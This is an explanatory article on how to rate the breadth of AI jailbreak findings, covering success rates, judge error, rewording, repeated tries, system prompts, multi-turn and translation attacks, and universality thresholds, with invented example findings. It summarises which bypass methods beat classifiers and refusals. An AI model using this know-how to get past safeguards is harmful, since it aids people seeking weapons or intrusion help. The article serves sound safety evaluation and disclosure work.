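# Rating AI vulnerabilities by how many users, models and contexts they affect

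## What it means for a safety failure to be broad

Companies that build large AI models try to stop them from helping with serious crimes, such as making weapons or breaking into computer networks. People keep finding ways around these protections, and some report what they find. The people at the company or in government who receive a report have to decide how serious the failure is. Much of that depends on how broad it is, meaning how many kinds of harmful help it unlocks, on how many models, and for how many people.

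Software security has long scored flaws for severity. The AI industry still had no agreed way to do the same in June 2026, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, the nonprofit he leads, which tests models for many of the big developers, finds that labs listen to its reports but then dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. A few rating scales now exist, including the 0-to-10 score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* and a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which Ferreira (2026) covered in November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

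### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse, limit who gets access, search past conversations for patterns of misuse, and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. This "safety margin" complicates any rating, because someone who bypasses the classifier may get only routine help that the margin was blocking.

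A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The word can refer, in increasing order of generality, to a prompt, which is an exact text; a template, which is a text with a slot for any request; or a technique, which is the general idea behind many templates. A developer who blocks one prompt may leave the technique still working. When Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks for FAR.AI's tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, they mostly adapted published methods rather than copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the widely circulated texts. A finding, meaning one reported safety failure, can therefore look narrow as a prompt and broad as a technique, so the person rating it has to say which is being tested.

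To measure a jailbreak's attack success rate, a tester puts a list of harmful requests through it and calculates the share that get real help. A judge decides what counts as real help. The judge can be a person or a program, which may be anything from a search for telltale phrases to a second language model. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) call the judge's task "a fundamental yet unresolved challenge" and find that existing methods often misread what a model wrote.

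Misreadings do not simply cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate that a tester should expect to measure as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. In their example two models have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%. A judge that recognises 90% of successes but also passes 30% of failures gives the first figure; one that recognises 76% and passes 16% gives the second.

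The number of tries matters too. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, it has about a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. A tester who counts any one of those tries as a success will therefore nearly always report one. The requests also have to be harmful to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier evaluation had filed under political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not violate it.

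### Rating a finding and rating a model

Testers use the same success rate to rate both models and findings, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. In a table of success rates with a row for every known jailbreak and a column for every model, a model's column shows how well it resists all the jailbreaks, while a jailbreak's row shows how widely it works across models.

Most published numbers measure how vulnerable individual models are to jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on four leading models. Of the random jailbreaks, 63 worked reliably on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, tested 39 models, and every one scored worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports UK AI Security Institute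 measurements of how long a jailbreak took on different models. For some, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

These figures are useful to someone choosing a model or to a developer estimating how much work is left, but they are not much help with a single report. Grok's developer can learn from a count of 63 that there is a lot to repair, but not whether any one of those jailbreaks works in one field of harm or all of them, or whether it would also work on a competitor's model.

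### The kinds of breadth

Task breadth is the number of different harmful requests, or whole domains such as cyber or chemical, on which one jailbreak works. People usually mean this kind of breadth when they call a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours.

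The word "universal" has no fixed meaning, so readers can't tell from it alone which domains a jailbreak covers. When Anthropic described its tests of Fable 5, it used the word for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, which can include a jailbreak that does nothing outside cyber. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber), so one that works only for explosives can qualify. Many of the jailbreaks they found by random search worked in a single domain, while the expert-guided ones more often worked in three or more.

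A jailbreak can also be broad in how much change it tolerates. Even an exact repeat may fail, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same input. Rewording the jailbreak may change the result, and so may the setting. The same text may have a different effect in a plain chat window than in a product whose maker has put standing instructions above whatever the user types. A jailbreak that survives light rewording is harder to block than one that doesn't, because an attacker may be able to reword it to get around the developer's first fix.

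A jailbreak transfers if it works on models other than the one the attacker made it for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes transfer from universality in its catalogue of attacks: a universal attack works across many separate queries, and an attack can have either property without the other. Transfer also differs from the problem that worries Timm and colleagues, in which an attacker looks for a weaker model after one refuses, because a transferable jailbreak lets the attacker reuse the same text on another model.

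The number of people who can use a jailbreak depends on its accessibility, meaning how little skill, money and special access it requires. In its draft severity scale of July 2026, Anthropic separates skill with language models from expertise in the harmful field, and notes that a finding can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, a jailbreak that anyone can paste may produce answers that only a trained specialist could use.

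Spread is how widely people have already copied, posted and used a jailbreak. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it. A jailbreak that any curious person would find within an hour is easy to discover even if nobody has posted it yet. Spread can also change overnight even if the model doesn't, so a rating that includes it goes out of date quickly.

Sometimes a failure is broad in all of these ways. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor also worked unchanged. This failure is clearly broad, even without a formula. Findings that are broad in one way and narrow in another are harder to rate.

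### Who the "affected users" are

One shortcut for measuring breadth would be to count the users a failure affects, as people do with ordinary software. DREAD, a Microsoft scoring scheme from 2003, includes a score for "Affected users". *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a university course text, describes the scale as running from 0 for no users to 10 for all of them. The users counted are the victims, such as the people whose mail a thief can read because of a hole in a mail program.

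In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Jailbreaks are a type of direct prompting attack, which NIST defines as one where the attacker is the system's primary user. NIST gives preventing harm to others as an example of what the restrictions that these attacks bypass are for. Those others may never have used the product. A count of "affected users" therefore measures how many people could misuse the model, most of whom never would. It gives almost no information about the number of victims, since one person with working instructions for a weapon could hurt thousands.

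In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants hostile text in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on it while working for somebody else. NIST notes that in many cases the person harmed is the primary user. Ten million users therefore again means up to ten million possible victims, much as with the mail program.

Microsoft and OpenAI both treat attacks on other users differently from harmful content that users request for themselves. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act in that user's name without a click from anyone, and as important if it needs some clicks. It classes requested harmful content only as in or out of scope, with no severity level. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports to its public safety bounty about attacker text that hijacks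 "a victim's agent" (a model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) if the hijacking works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks from that programme and runs occasional private campaigns on certain harms, such as biological risk.

In a June 2024 post, Microsoft argued that severity should be assigned to the event that results from a jailbreak, not to the technique itself. It treated harmful content returned to a single user as an isolated incident with limited effect. This is sensible if the worry is that a user will see something offensive, but it works poorly when the content is help with a weapon, because the danger comes entirely from the single user who reads the answer. It also gives developers little basis for judging severity before anything has happened, which is when reports usually arrive and when fixes do the most good. By mid-2026, Microsoft was among the companies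 working with Anthropic on a common way to score jailbreaks.

### Findings X and Y

The two findings below, the models and all the numbers are invented. Both findings are jailbreaks, so the users to count are possible attackers. The five models, M1 to M5, come from four vendors, with M1 and M2 from the same one. Testers try each finding in five domains, D1 to D5.

Finding X succeeds on 90% of requests in every domain on M1. It succeeds on 10% on M2 and never works on the other three models. Most rewordings break it. It took an expert 40 hours to find, far more than the 7 hours Davies gave for models that had become much harder to break. Only the person who reported it knows how it works.

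Finding Y gives the same results on all five models: 80% in two domains, 15% in two others and 10% in the fifth, for an average of 40%. It still works when reworded. Anyone can paste it into a free chat, and someone has posted it on a forum.

The grid gives the success rate of X first and of Y second, in percent, with rates above 75% in bold.

| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
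| M1 | **90** / **80** | **90** / **80** | **90** / 15 | **90** / 15 | **90** / 10 |
| M2 | 10 / **80** | 10 / **80** | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 10 |
| M3 | 0 / **80** | 0 / **80** | 0 / 15 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 10 |
| M4 | 0 / **80** | 0 / **80** | 0 / 15 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 10 |
| M5 | 0 / **80** | 0 / **80** | 0 / 15 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 10 |

Whether X or Y is broader depends on how breadth is measured and for which vendor. At the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues used, X succeeds in 5 of the 25 cells and Y in 10. Y also has the higher average over the whole grid, 40% against 20%. At a threshold of 85%, however, X still succeeds in five cells and Y in none. The vendor of M1 and M2 has one model on which X works in every domain and Y in only two, while the vendor of M3 can ignore X. The grid also leaves out the forum, the 40 hours and the rewordings. These all count towards Y's breadth, but it is hard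 to say how many forum readers should weigh as much as three more domains on M1.

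## Testing whether the failure survives rewording, repetition and a new setting

A jailbreak report usually shows one prompt sent to one model and one answer the model should have refused to give. That proves the failure happened once. The person rating the failure needs to know whether it would happen again with different words, on another try or in another product. Before testing this, they have to decide what they are rating.

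### One finding or a hundred

The tester can rate the exact prompt, the template behind it or the technique. The exact prompt is good evidence because anyone can paste it and see what happens. But rating the exact prompt makes nearly every finding look narrow, because it contains a single harmful request and a developer may be able to block it with a simple text match.

The technique is closer to what the developer has to repair. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two families of attack under many settings. Even the best setting in each family failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. But a technique has no clear boundary. "Persuade the model" covers thousands of possible texts, and a tester who counts the best result from any of them will almost always rate the technique as broad.

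The template is probably the best unit to score because it is fixed enough to test and general enough to use with a list of harmful requests. The tester can keep the prompt on file as evidence. To learn about the technique, the tester can write several new templates from the same idea and record how many work.

The number of findings also depends on what counts as one finding. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compares 34 attack methods, 10 of which produce more than 100 variants for a single harmful request. Someone who counted every variant separately would record each of those 10 methods as more than 100 jailbreaks. A sensible rule is to merge two reports if one fix would stop both.

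Near-duplicates among the harmful requests cause a similar problem. If a test list contains five versions of one request, a jailbreak that works on that request is counted as five successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, avoided this by using 50 requests that earlier researchers had picked from a popular list to remove the repeats.

### Rewording the wrapper and the request

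In a template, the text around the request is called the wrapper. The tester should reword the wrapper and the request one at a time, because if both change and the jailbreak stops working, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Rewording the wrapper shows how well the jailbreak would survive a first fix. Rewording the request shows whether the wrapper caused the failure or the reporter happened to phrase the request in a way the model handles badly.

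Phrasing alone can change whether a model gives harmful help. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. They sent each request in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests failed in the original form but got harmful help in at least one other. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests succeeded in the original form and 27.8% in at least one of the five.

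No single form was the most dangerous on every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made harmful help less likely. The models are now old (the others were two versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), so the method is more useful today than the rates.

Testing five wordings also means making five attempts, which could itself expose more failures. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with the randomness setting at its lowest. None of the 370 requests produced a new failure. With varied wordings, 9.2% did on one of these models and 6.2% on the other. The same issue arises with wrappers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, reports that several wrappers exposed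 more failures than one, but attributes this to the extra attempts. A tester who tries ten rewordings should therefore compare them with ten tries of the original.

Rewording can also change what the request asks for. A judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. If the new version asks for something milder, answering it doesn't reproduce the original failure, and refusing it is only weak evidence of safety.

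There is no agreed number of rewordings to test. In this experiment, testing one form found, on average, 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. Those figures apply only to these five forms, but they suggest that even two or three rewordings are much better than none.

The judge needs the same tests, and so does any filter that screens the answers. *Guarding the Meaning*, a 2025 paper on such filters, tested Llama Guard 3 on harmless refusals that were worded differently. The average safety score hardly changed, but in the worst cases rewording a refusal moved its score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

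### Trying again

The tester should also rerun the unchanged text. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a jailbreak has a 5% chance of working on each independent try, someone who pastes it 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

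Real tries are not independent in this way, mainly because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half the requests on a list have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 50 tries only about half the requests have succeeded, not 92%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own unknown probability. Filters also make tries dependent, since a filter that blocks a text once will usually block it again. Real attackers, however, learn from each refusal and change their next attempt, which can raise their chance of success.

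Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured how large the gap can be. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 100 times to small open models, using an encoding attack, which restates a request in a form that hides its intent. The models were protected by SAGE, a published defence that instructs them to judge each request before answering it. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions from the success rate per try.

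| Model | Success per try | Formula's prediction for 100 tries | Requests that succeeded within 100 tries | Requests that got actionable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 99% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.8% | 83% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 20% | 15% | 1% |

The last column comes from a second round of grading, in which Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the successful answers into filler, partial help and actionable help, meaning specifics that someone could use. On Llama, 53% of the 469 successful answers were filler and 12% were actionable. A rater who reported that the attack unlocks 67 requests out of 100, rather than the 24 in the last column, would overstate the useful help almost threefold. The grader could make mistakes too, so 24 is an estimate, but it's the better number to plan around.

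Success per try can also mislead in the other direction, making one defence look far better than another when it does no better against a persistent attacker. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But after 100 tries, 12 requests had got past SAGE and 10 past the classifier.

An attacker may gain more from repeating a text or from rewording it, depending on the safeguard. On Llama, the researchers sent one fixed encoded text per request 100 times, which got 67 requests past SAGE but only 13 past the classifier. When they reworded the request for every try, the classifier's figure rose to 57. SAGE's rose to 74, an increase within the margin of error. SAGE relies on the model itself to judge the request, so each try is another chance for the model to misjudge it. The classifier mostly gives the same text the same verdict.

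Different texts also aren't always different attempts. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases of each request with 100 copies containing random typographical noise. One filter let through 93 requests at least once with the noise and 67 with the paraphrases, while another let through 53 with the noise and 86 with the paraphrases. Counting distinct texts would have missed this difference between noise and paraphrasing.

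In an early run of the project, the attack sent the same text every time to a model whose randomness was switched off, so the 100 tries were one try repeated 100 times. Each answer looked normal on its own. The researchers caught the mistake, turned the randomness up and reran everything. They recommend counting the distinct answers to each request. That count should be close to the number of tries unless a filter keeps returning the same canned refusal.

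Testers should also repeat the bare request, because repetition can succeed without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, each of their 50 requests 100 times. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, all 50 counted as successes under a search for refusal phrases, half under a language-model judge, and about 42% under an informal reading by hand. A jailbreak's success rate over 100 tries has to beat that baseline, which depends heavily on how responses are judged.

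All these counts require only one success, which suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer. An attacker who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may need a method that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed. Under that rule, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten of ten independent tries.

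### A stability score that rewards failure

Xu and colleagues propose a single number for reliability. The tester runs the attack repeatedly on each of K harmful requests, which gives success rates α₁ to α_K. Stability is the standard deviation of those rates:

β = std(α₁, …, α_K)

A low β means the attack succeeds at about the same rate on every request, which the survey treats as high stability. But an attack that always fails has a success rate of zero on every request, so its standard deviation is zero and it scores as perfectly stable, just like an attack that always works.

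Finding X shows the problem if we treat each domain's success rate as the rate for a single request. β is 0 both on M1, where X succeeds 90% of the time in all five domains, and on M3, where it never succeeds. Finding Y, with rates of 80%, 80%, 15%, 15% and 10%, has a β of 0.33 and so appears the least reliable of these results.

The published scores have the same weakness. Two attacks in the survey rely on manipulative strategies that people designed. One averaged 67% success across ten models and scored 0.44 for stability, where lower means more stable. The other averaged 26% and scored 0.12, so the weaker attack looks much more dependable.

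The table of scores also doesn't seem to follow the definition. It gives a separate β for each question, based on ten attack texts, and most of the non-zero entries are 0.30, 0.40, 0.46, 0.49 or 0.50. Those are the values of √(α(1 − α)), the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results with average α. Calculated this way, β is 0.30 for either one or nine successes in ten, and zero for either ten failures or ten successes, so it is only worth reporting next to the average success rate. A simpler alternative is the share of requests on which the jailbreak works at least, say, eight times out of ten.

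### Changing the setting

The remaining tests each change one part of the setting: the language, the system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions), the number of turns, or whether the model is chatting or acting as an agent.

Studies disagree on whether translating a harmful request makes it more likely to succeed. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against the open models Olmo, Gemma and Apertus. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran 1,235 security-related tasks on a set of models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Korean versions generally drew less harmful content than the English ones. When they removed the jailbreak wrappers and asked directly, closed models remained slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe. Part of the apparent protection therefore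 seems to have come from wrappers that worked less well in Korean, which is another reason to test the wrapper and the request separately.

A vulnerability may also fail to reproduce in another language only because the translation is bad. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translation alone no longer works well as an attack, yet human translation raised success rates by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu compared with machine translation. Even one good translation isn't enough. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested 18 languages and four ways of changing the language, including mixing languages and switching scripts, and each exposed a different pattern of weaknesses.

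Translation attacks are also hard to judge. When Nguyen and colleagues tested one on three older models, its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured by a language-model judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers were the request translated back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help.

The number of turns can affect a jailbreak's success more than the language does. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, the success rate of English attacks that spread the harmful intent over several turns ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o-mini, well above the rate for translated single messages. If a reported jailbreak fails as a single message, the tester should still try it over several turns.

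The effect of a system prompt is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues tested a defence that adds a safety reminder to the system prompt. It cut a persuasion attack's successes by 94% on Llama 3 8B but by only about 1% on Mistral 7B. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that the jailbreak fails wherever the product's maker has added sensible instructions.

Filters around the model are part of the setting too. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December 2026 in *Toward a safer future*. For the index, it tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. A finding on an open model may therefore need two ratings, one for the model alone and one for a product that screens the model's inputs and outputs.

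Tests on agents need a different definition of success because an agent can run commands and use other software. The harm may lie in what it does, and a judge that reads only the final message can miss it. Artificial Analysis left malicious tool calls out of the first version of its index. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on teams of agents in which the effect of reframing or delegating a harmful task varied widely between models. A jailbreak's success or failure in chat is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work in an agent.

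### X and Y under test

Both findings work on many requests, so the tester rates both as templates. The 30 slightly different copies now in Y's forum thread count as one finding because they share one idea and one fix would stop them all. The tester then runs both templates on M1 in domain D1. The findings and the results are invented.

| Test | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported text, one try | 90% | 80% |
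| Wrapper reworded, average of 20 versions | 12% | 76% |
| Request reworded, wrapper unchanged | 88% | 79% |
| Reported text, up to 20 tries | 97% | 86% |
| Reported text under a customer's system prompt | 35% | 74% |

X depends on its exact wrapper and on a plain chat window. The vendor could probably block the text within a day, and most light rewordings would fail anyway. However, the expert who needed 40 hours to find X might use the same idea to find another template. Y hardly changes in any of the tests, so blocking the posted text would achieve little.

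Repetition matters most where Y looks weak. In D3, Y succeeds on 15% of requests. If tries were independent, the formula would give 96% after 20 of them, making Y as broad as X on M1. When the tester reruns D3, the rate rises only to 22%, because most of the requests fail every time. On this evidence Y remains a two-domain jailbreak, but a result near 96% would have required a different rating.

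## Measuring how many harmful tasks one jailbreak unlocks

To measure task breadth, a tester keeps the jailbreak fixed and changes the harmful request, first within one domain and then across several. The result depends heavily on which requests the tester includes and how many must succeed for the jailbreak to count as universal. Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR.AI each use a different threshold for this.

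### Three bars for "universal"

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a page of rules for outside testers, describes a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the request, whereas a narrow one depends on the details of a particular question. The definition doesn't specify how many requests a universal jailbreak must work on. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions and grades the answers on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy. A jailbreak can therefore count as universal even if no one has tried it on a cyber or chemical request. In an earlier round, Anthropic (2025) defined a universal jailbreak as one that works "across many topics", but it was only interested in topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

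OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), used ten biology and chemistry questions and had a separate category for teams that needed several prompts to get all the answers. Several prompts that each get a few answers show that a model can be jailbroken in several ways, but none of those jailbreaks is broad. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6.

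The all-questions rule comes from Anthropic's early tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about which content to allow. Testers received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew a detailed answer to every one. They found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts. Anthropic published these results in early 2025, but they are out of date because it has since replaced both the filters and the model behind them.

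FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75% in at least one of five domains is lower but covers a wider range. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the post that launched the study, compares a jailbreak that exceeds this threshold to "a reusable key".

Suppose a jailbreak has a 90% chance of succeeding on each question, independently. It would succeed on all questions in a set of five 59% of the time (0.9^5) and in a set of ten 35% of the time (0.9^10). It would almost always meet FAR.AI's threshold, which uses 72 requests per domain. But if it worked only for explosives, neither biology programme would detect it.

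### Why breadth matters, and when one answer is enough

Gleave explained FAR.AI's choice in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A serious attack takes several steps. Someone breaking into a network has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and use that code against a real system. If a jailbreak helps only with the first step, the attacker has to find another jailbreak for each remaining step, and Gleave thinks that is enough work to deter many attackers. FAR.AI scores each domain separately because attackers have different goals. Ransomware gangs mostly don't build bombs, so a jailbreak that works in only one domain can still give one kind of attacker everything they need.

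A jailbreak that works on most requests can still fail on a project with several steps. If it works on 75% of requests, the chance that it works on all the steps of a six-step project is 18% (0.75^6). If it works on 95% of requests, the chance is 74%. But an attacker who can already do four of the steps needs help with only two, and the 75% jailbreak works on both 56% of the time. Attackers can also reword a failed request and try again.

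Gleave himself raised the main objection, that people may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks. If an attacker lacks one key step in making a complicated weapon, a jailbreak that extracts only that step could be extremely valuable. Breadth is a useful proxy when the rater doesn't know which step the attacker is missing, because a jailbreak that covers most of the domain is more likely to cover that step. When a subject expert can name the hardest step, the tester should try that request directly, and a success there should count for more than a low average across tasks.

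### How FAR.AI ran its study

Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous to answer even if the user gave no reason for asking. The team therefore avoided requests like how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun once the intent is removed. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests. The other half are less technical and make the harmful purpose obvious.

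The researchers first sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. None of the openly harmful requests succeeded on any of the four models. A few technical requests did, and the highest count was 7 of 36, for radiological and nuclear requests on Grok 4.5. The jailbreaks therefore caused most of the later successes.

The team built its jailbreaks from 67 components. Of these, 23 carry the request itself, and the others change how it looks or add pressure, for instance with a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. For the random pool, the team spread 1,000 variants evenly over the 23 core components and chose the other components at random. For the expert pool, one experienced tester wrote 500 variants, also spread evenly over the core components, and chose the additions freely. No variant adapted to the model's replies,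 and the team tested the models only in chat, without tools, so a persistent attacker could do better than these results suggest.

Running every variant on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million runs, so the team screened the variants in stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success needed to continue or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
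| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage cut the initial work to 240,000 runs and probably lost few good candidates. By the binomial formula, a variant that normally scores 75% has about a 97% chance of getting at least four successes in eight, compared with about 6% for one that normally scores 20%.

Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer had to pass all three. The first rated how fully the answer complied and the second rated whether it addressed the request, with a passing score of 0.75 for each. The third compared the answer with a checklist of harmful details for that request, with a passing score of 0.5. This is much stricter than searching for a phrase such as "Sure, I can help". Models now often respond to a dangerous request with a harmless partial answer. Gleave gives the example of a question about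 building explosives that gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians.

None of the judges checked whether the details were correct. In the interview, Gleave cited one experiment in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy on maths questions by up to 92%. He also cited newer work from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. A rater shouldn't assume an answer is wrong because a jailbreak produced it, but a subject expert should check the answer if the finding is serious.

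### How many domains the jailbreaks covered

Of the 1,000 variants in the random pool, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 in the expert pool, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. Neither pool produced one on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding none in 1,000 random draws is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, so if the draws were representative, hundreds of thousands of the 100 million combinations could still work on those two models.

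Many of the expert pool's 385 successes share components, so they are also not 385 separate findings. To estimate an attacker's costs, Timm and colleagues discounted near-duplicates. They measured the overlap between two variants by removing any components that every variant has, then dividing the number the two share by the number that appear in either. Two variants with four remaining components each, three of them shared, have an overlap of 3/5. The rule of merging reports that one fix would stop could reduce the number of findings to far below 385.

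The expert-built jailbreaks tended to cover more domains than the random ones. Gleave recalled that the broadest jailbreak covered four. Biology was the only domain on Grok 4.5 where neither pool produced a universal jailbreak. Random search found none for biology on Gemini either. The launch post says that one attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". That attack may have got some answers in biology, but not enough to count as universal there.

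Filters probably explain much of this. When the team sent plain biology requests, Gemini's service blocked 97% to 100% of them before they reached the model, and Grok's blocked 81% to 83%. Gemini's service blocked none of the plain radiological, explosives or cyber requests. Davies reports a similar gap in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. When a jailbreak fails on biology, a filter may therefore be the reason, and the same jailbreak could unlock more tasks in a product without that filter.

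The domain count also depends a lot on the model. The expert variants had higher success rates than the random ones, but both pools tended to do best in the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations. If most jailbreaks on a model work in chemistry and fail in biology, another one that does the same isn't unusual.

These patterns can change with each new model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For Gemini 4 Neon, added to the tracker in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, so biology no longer looks better protected on that model. These figures are averages over many attacks, so they don't measure how broad any one attack is.

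### What a 75% average can hide

In each domain, the 36 technical requests cover six topics, with six requests per topic. A jailbreak could fail on every technical request in three topics, succeed on everything else and score 54 out of 72, or exactly 75%. In cyber, those three topics could be network intrusion, malware and privilege escalation. Gleave said in the interview that a jailbreak that found bugs but didn't help with the operational parts of an attack would not be universal, yet such a jailbreak could still pass on its average score.

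FAR.AI's report sets the threshold at "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, so this extreme case would pass only under the second. Milder versions would pass under both. The tester can guard against this by reporting the success rate for the weakest topic next to the average.

### A result close to the bar

Suppose a tester uses only the 36 technical requests for one domain, and the jailbreak succeeds on 28. That is 78%, just above the bar. But 36 requests are a small sample of all those an attacker might make, and another 36 could give a different result. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying rates that fit the data:

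(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 28 successes in 36, the interval is about 62% to 88%. The jailbreak could be well above the bar or well below it.

Doubling the list to 72 requests still leaves a wide interval. With 56 successes, the measured rate is still 78% and the interval is 67% to 86%. For the whole interval to lie above 75%, the jailbreak needs 62 successes, or 86%. Timm and colleagues used 72 requests in their final stage, but they calculated that telling an 85% jailbreak from a 75% one takes 103, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing the weaker one and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one.

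A variant that normally scores 70% would still reach 54 successes in 72 about one time in five. Some of the hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini would therefore probably fall just short of the threshold normally, and passed by chance. This hardly matters when comparing hundreds of jailbreaks with none, but it could change the rating of a single finding.

### Successes the judges missed

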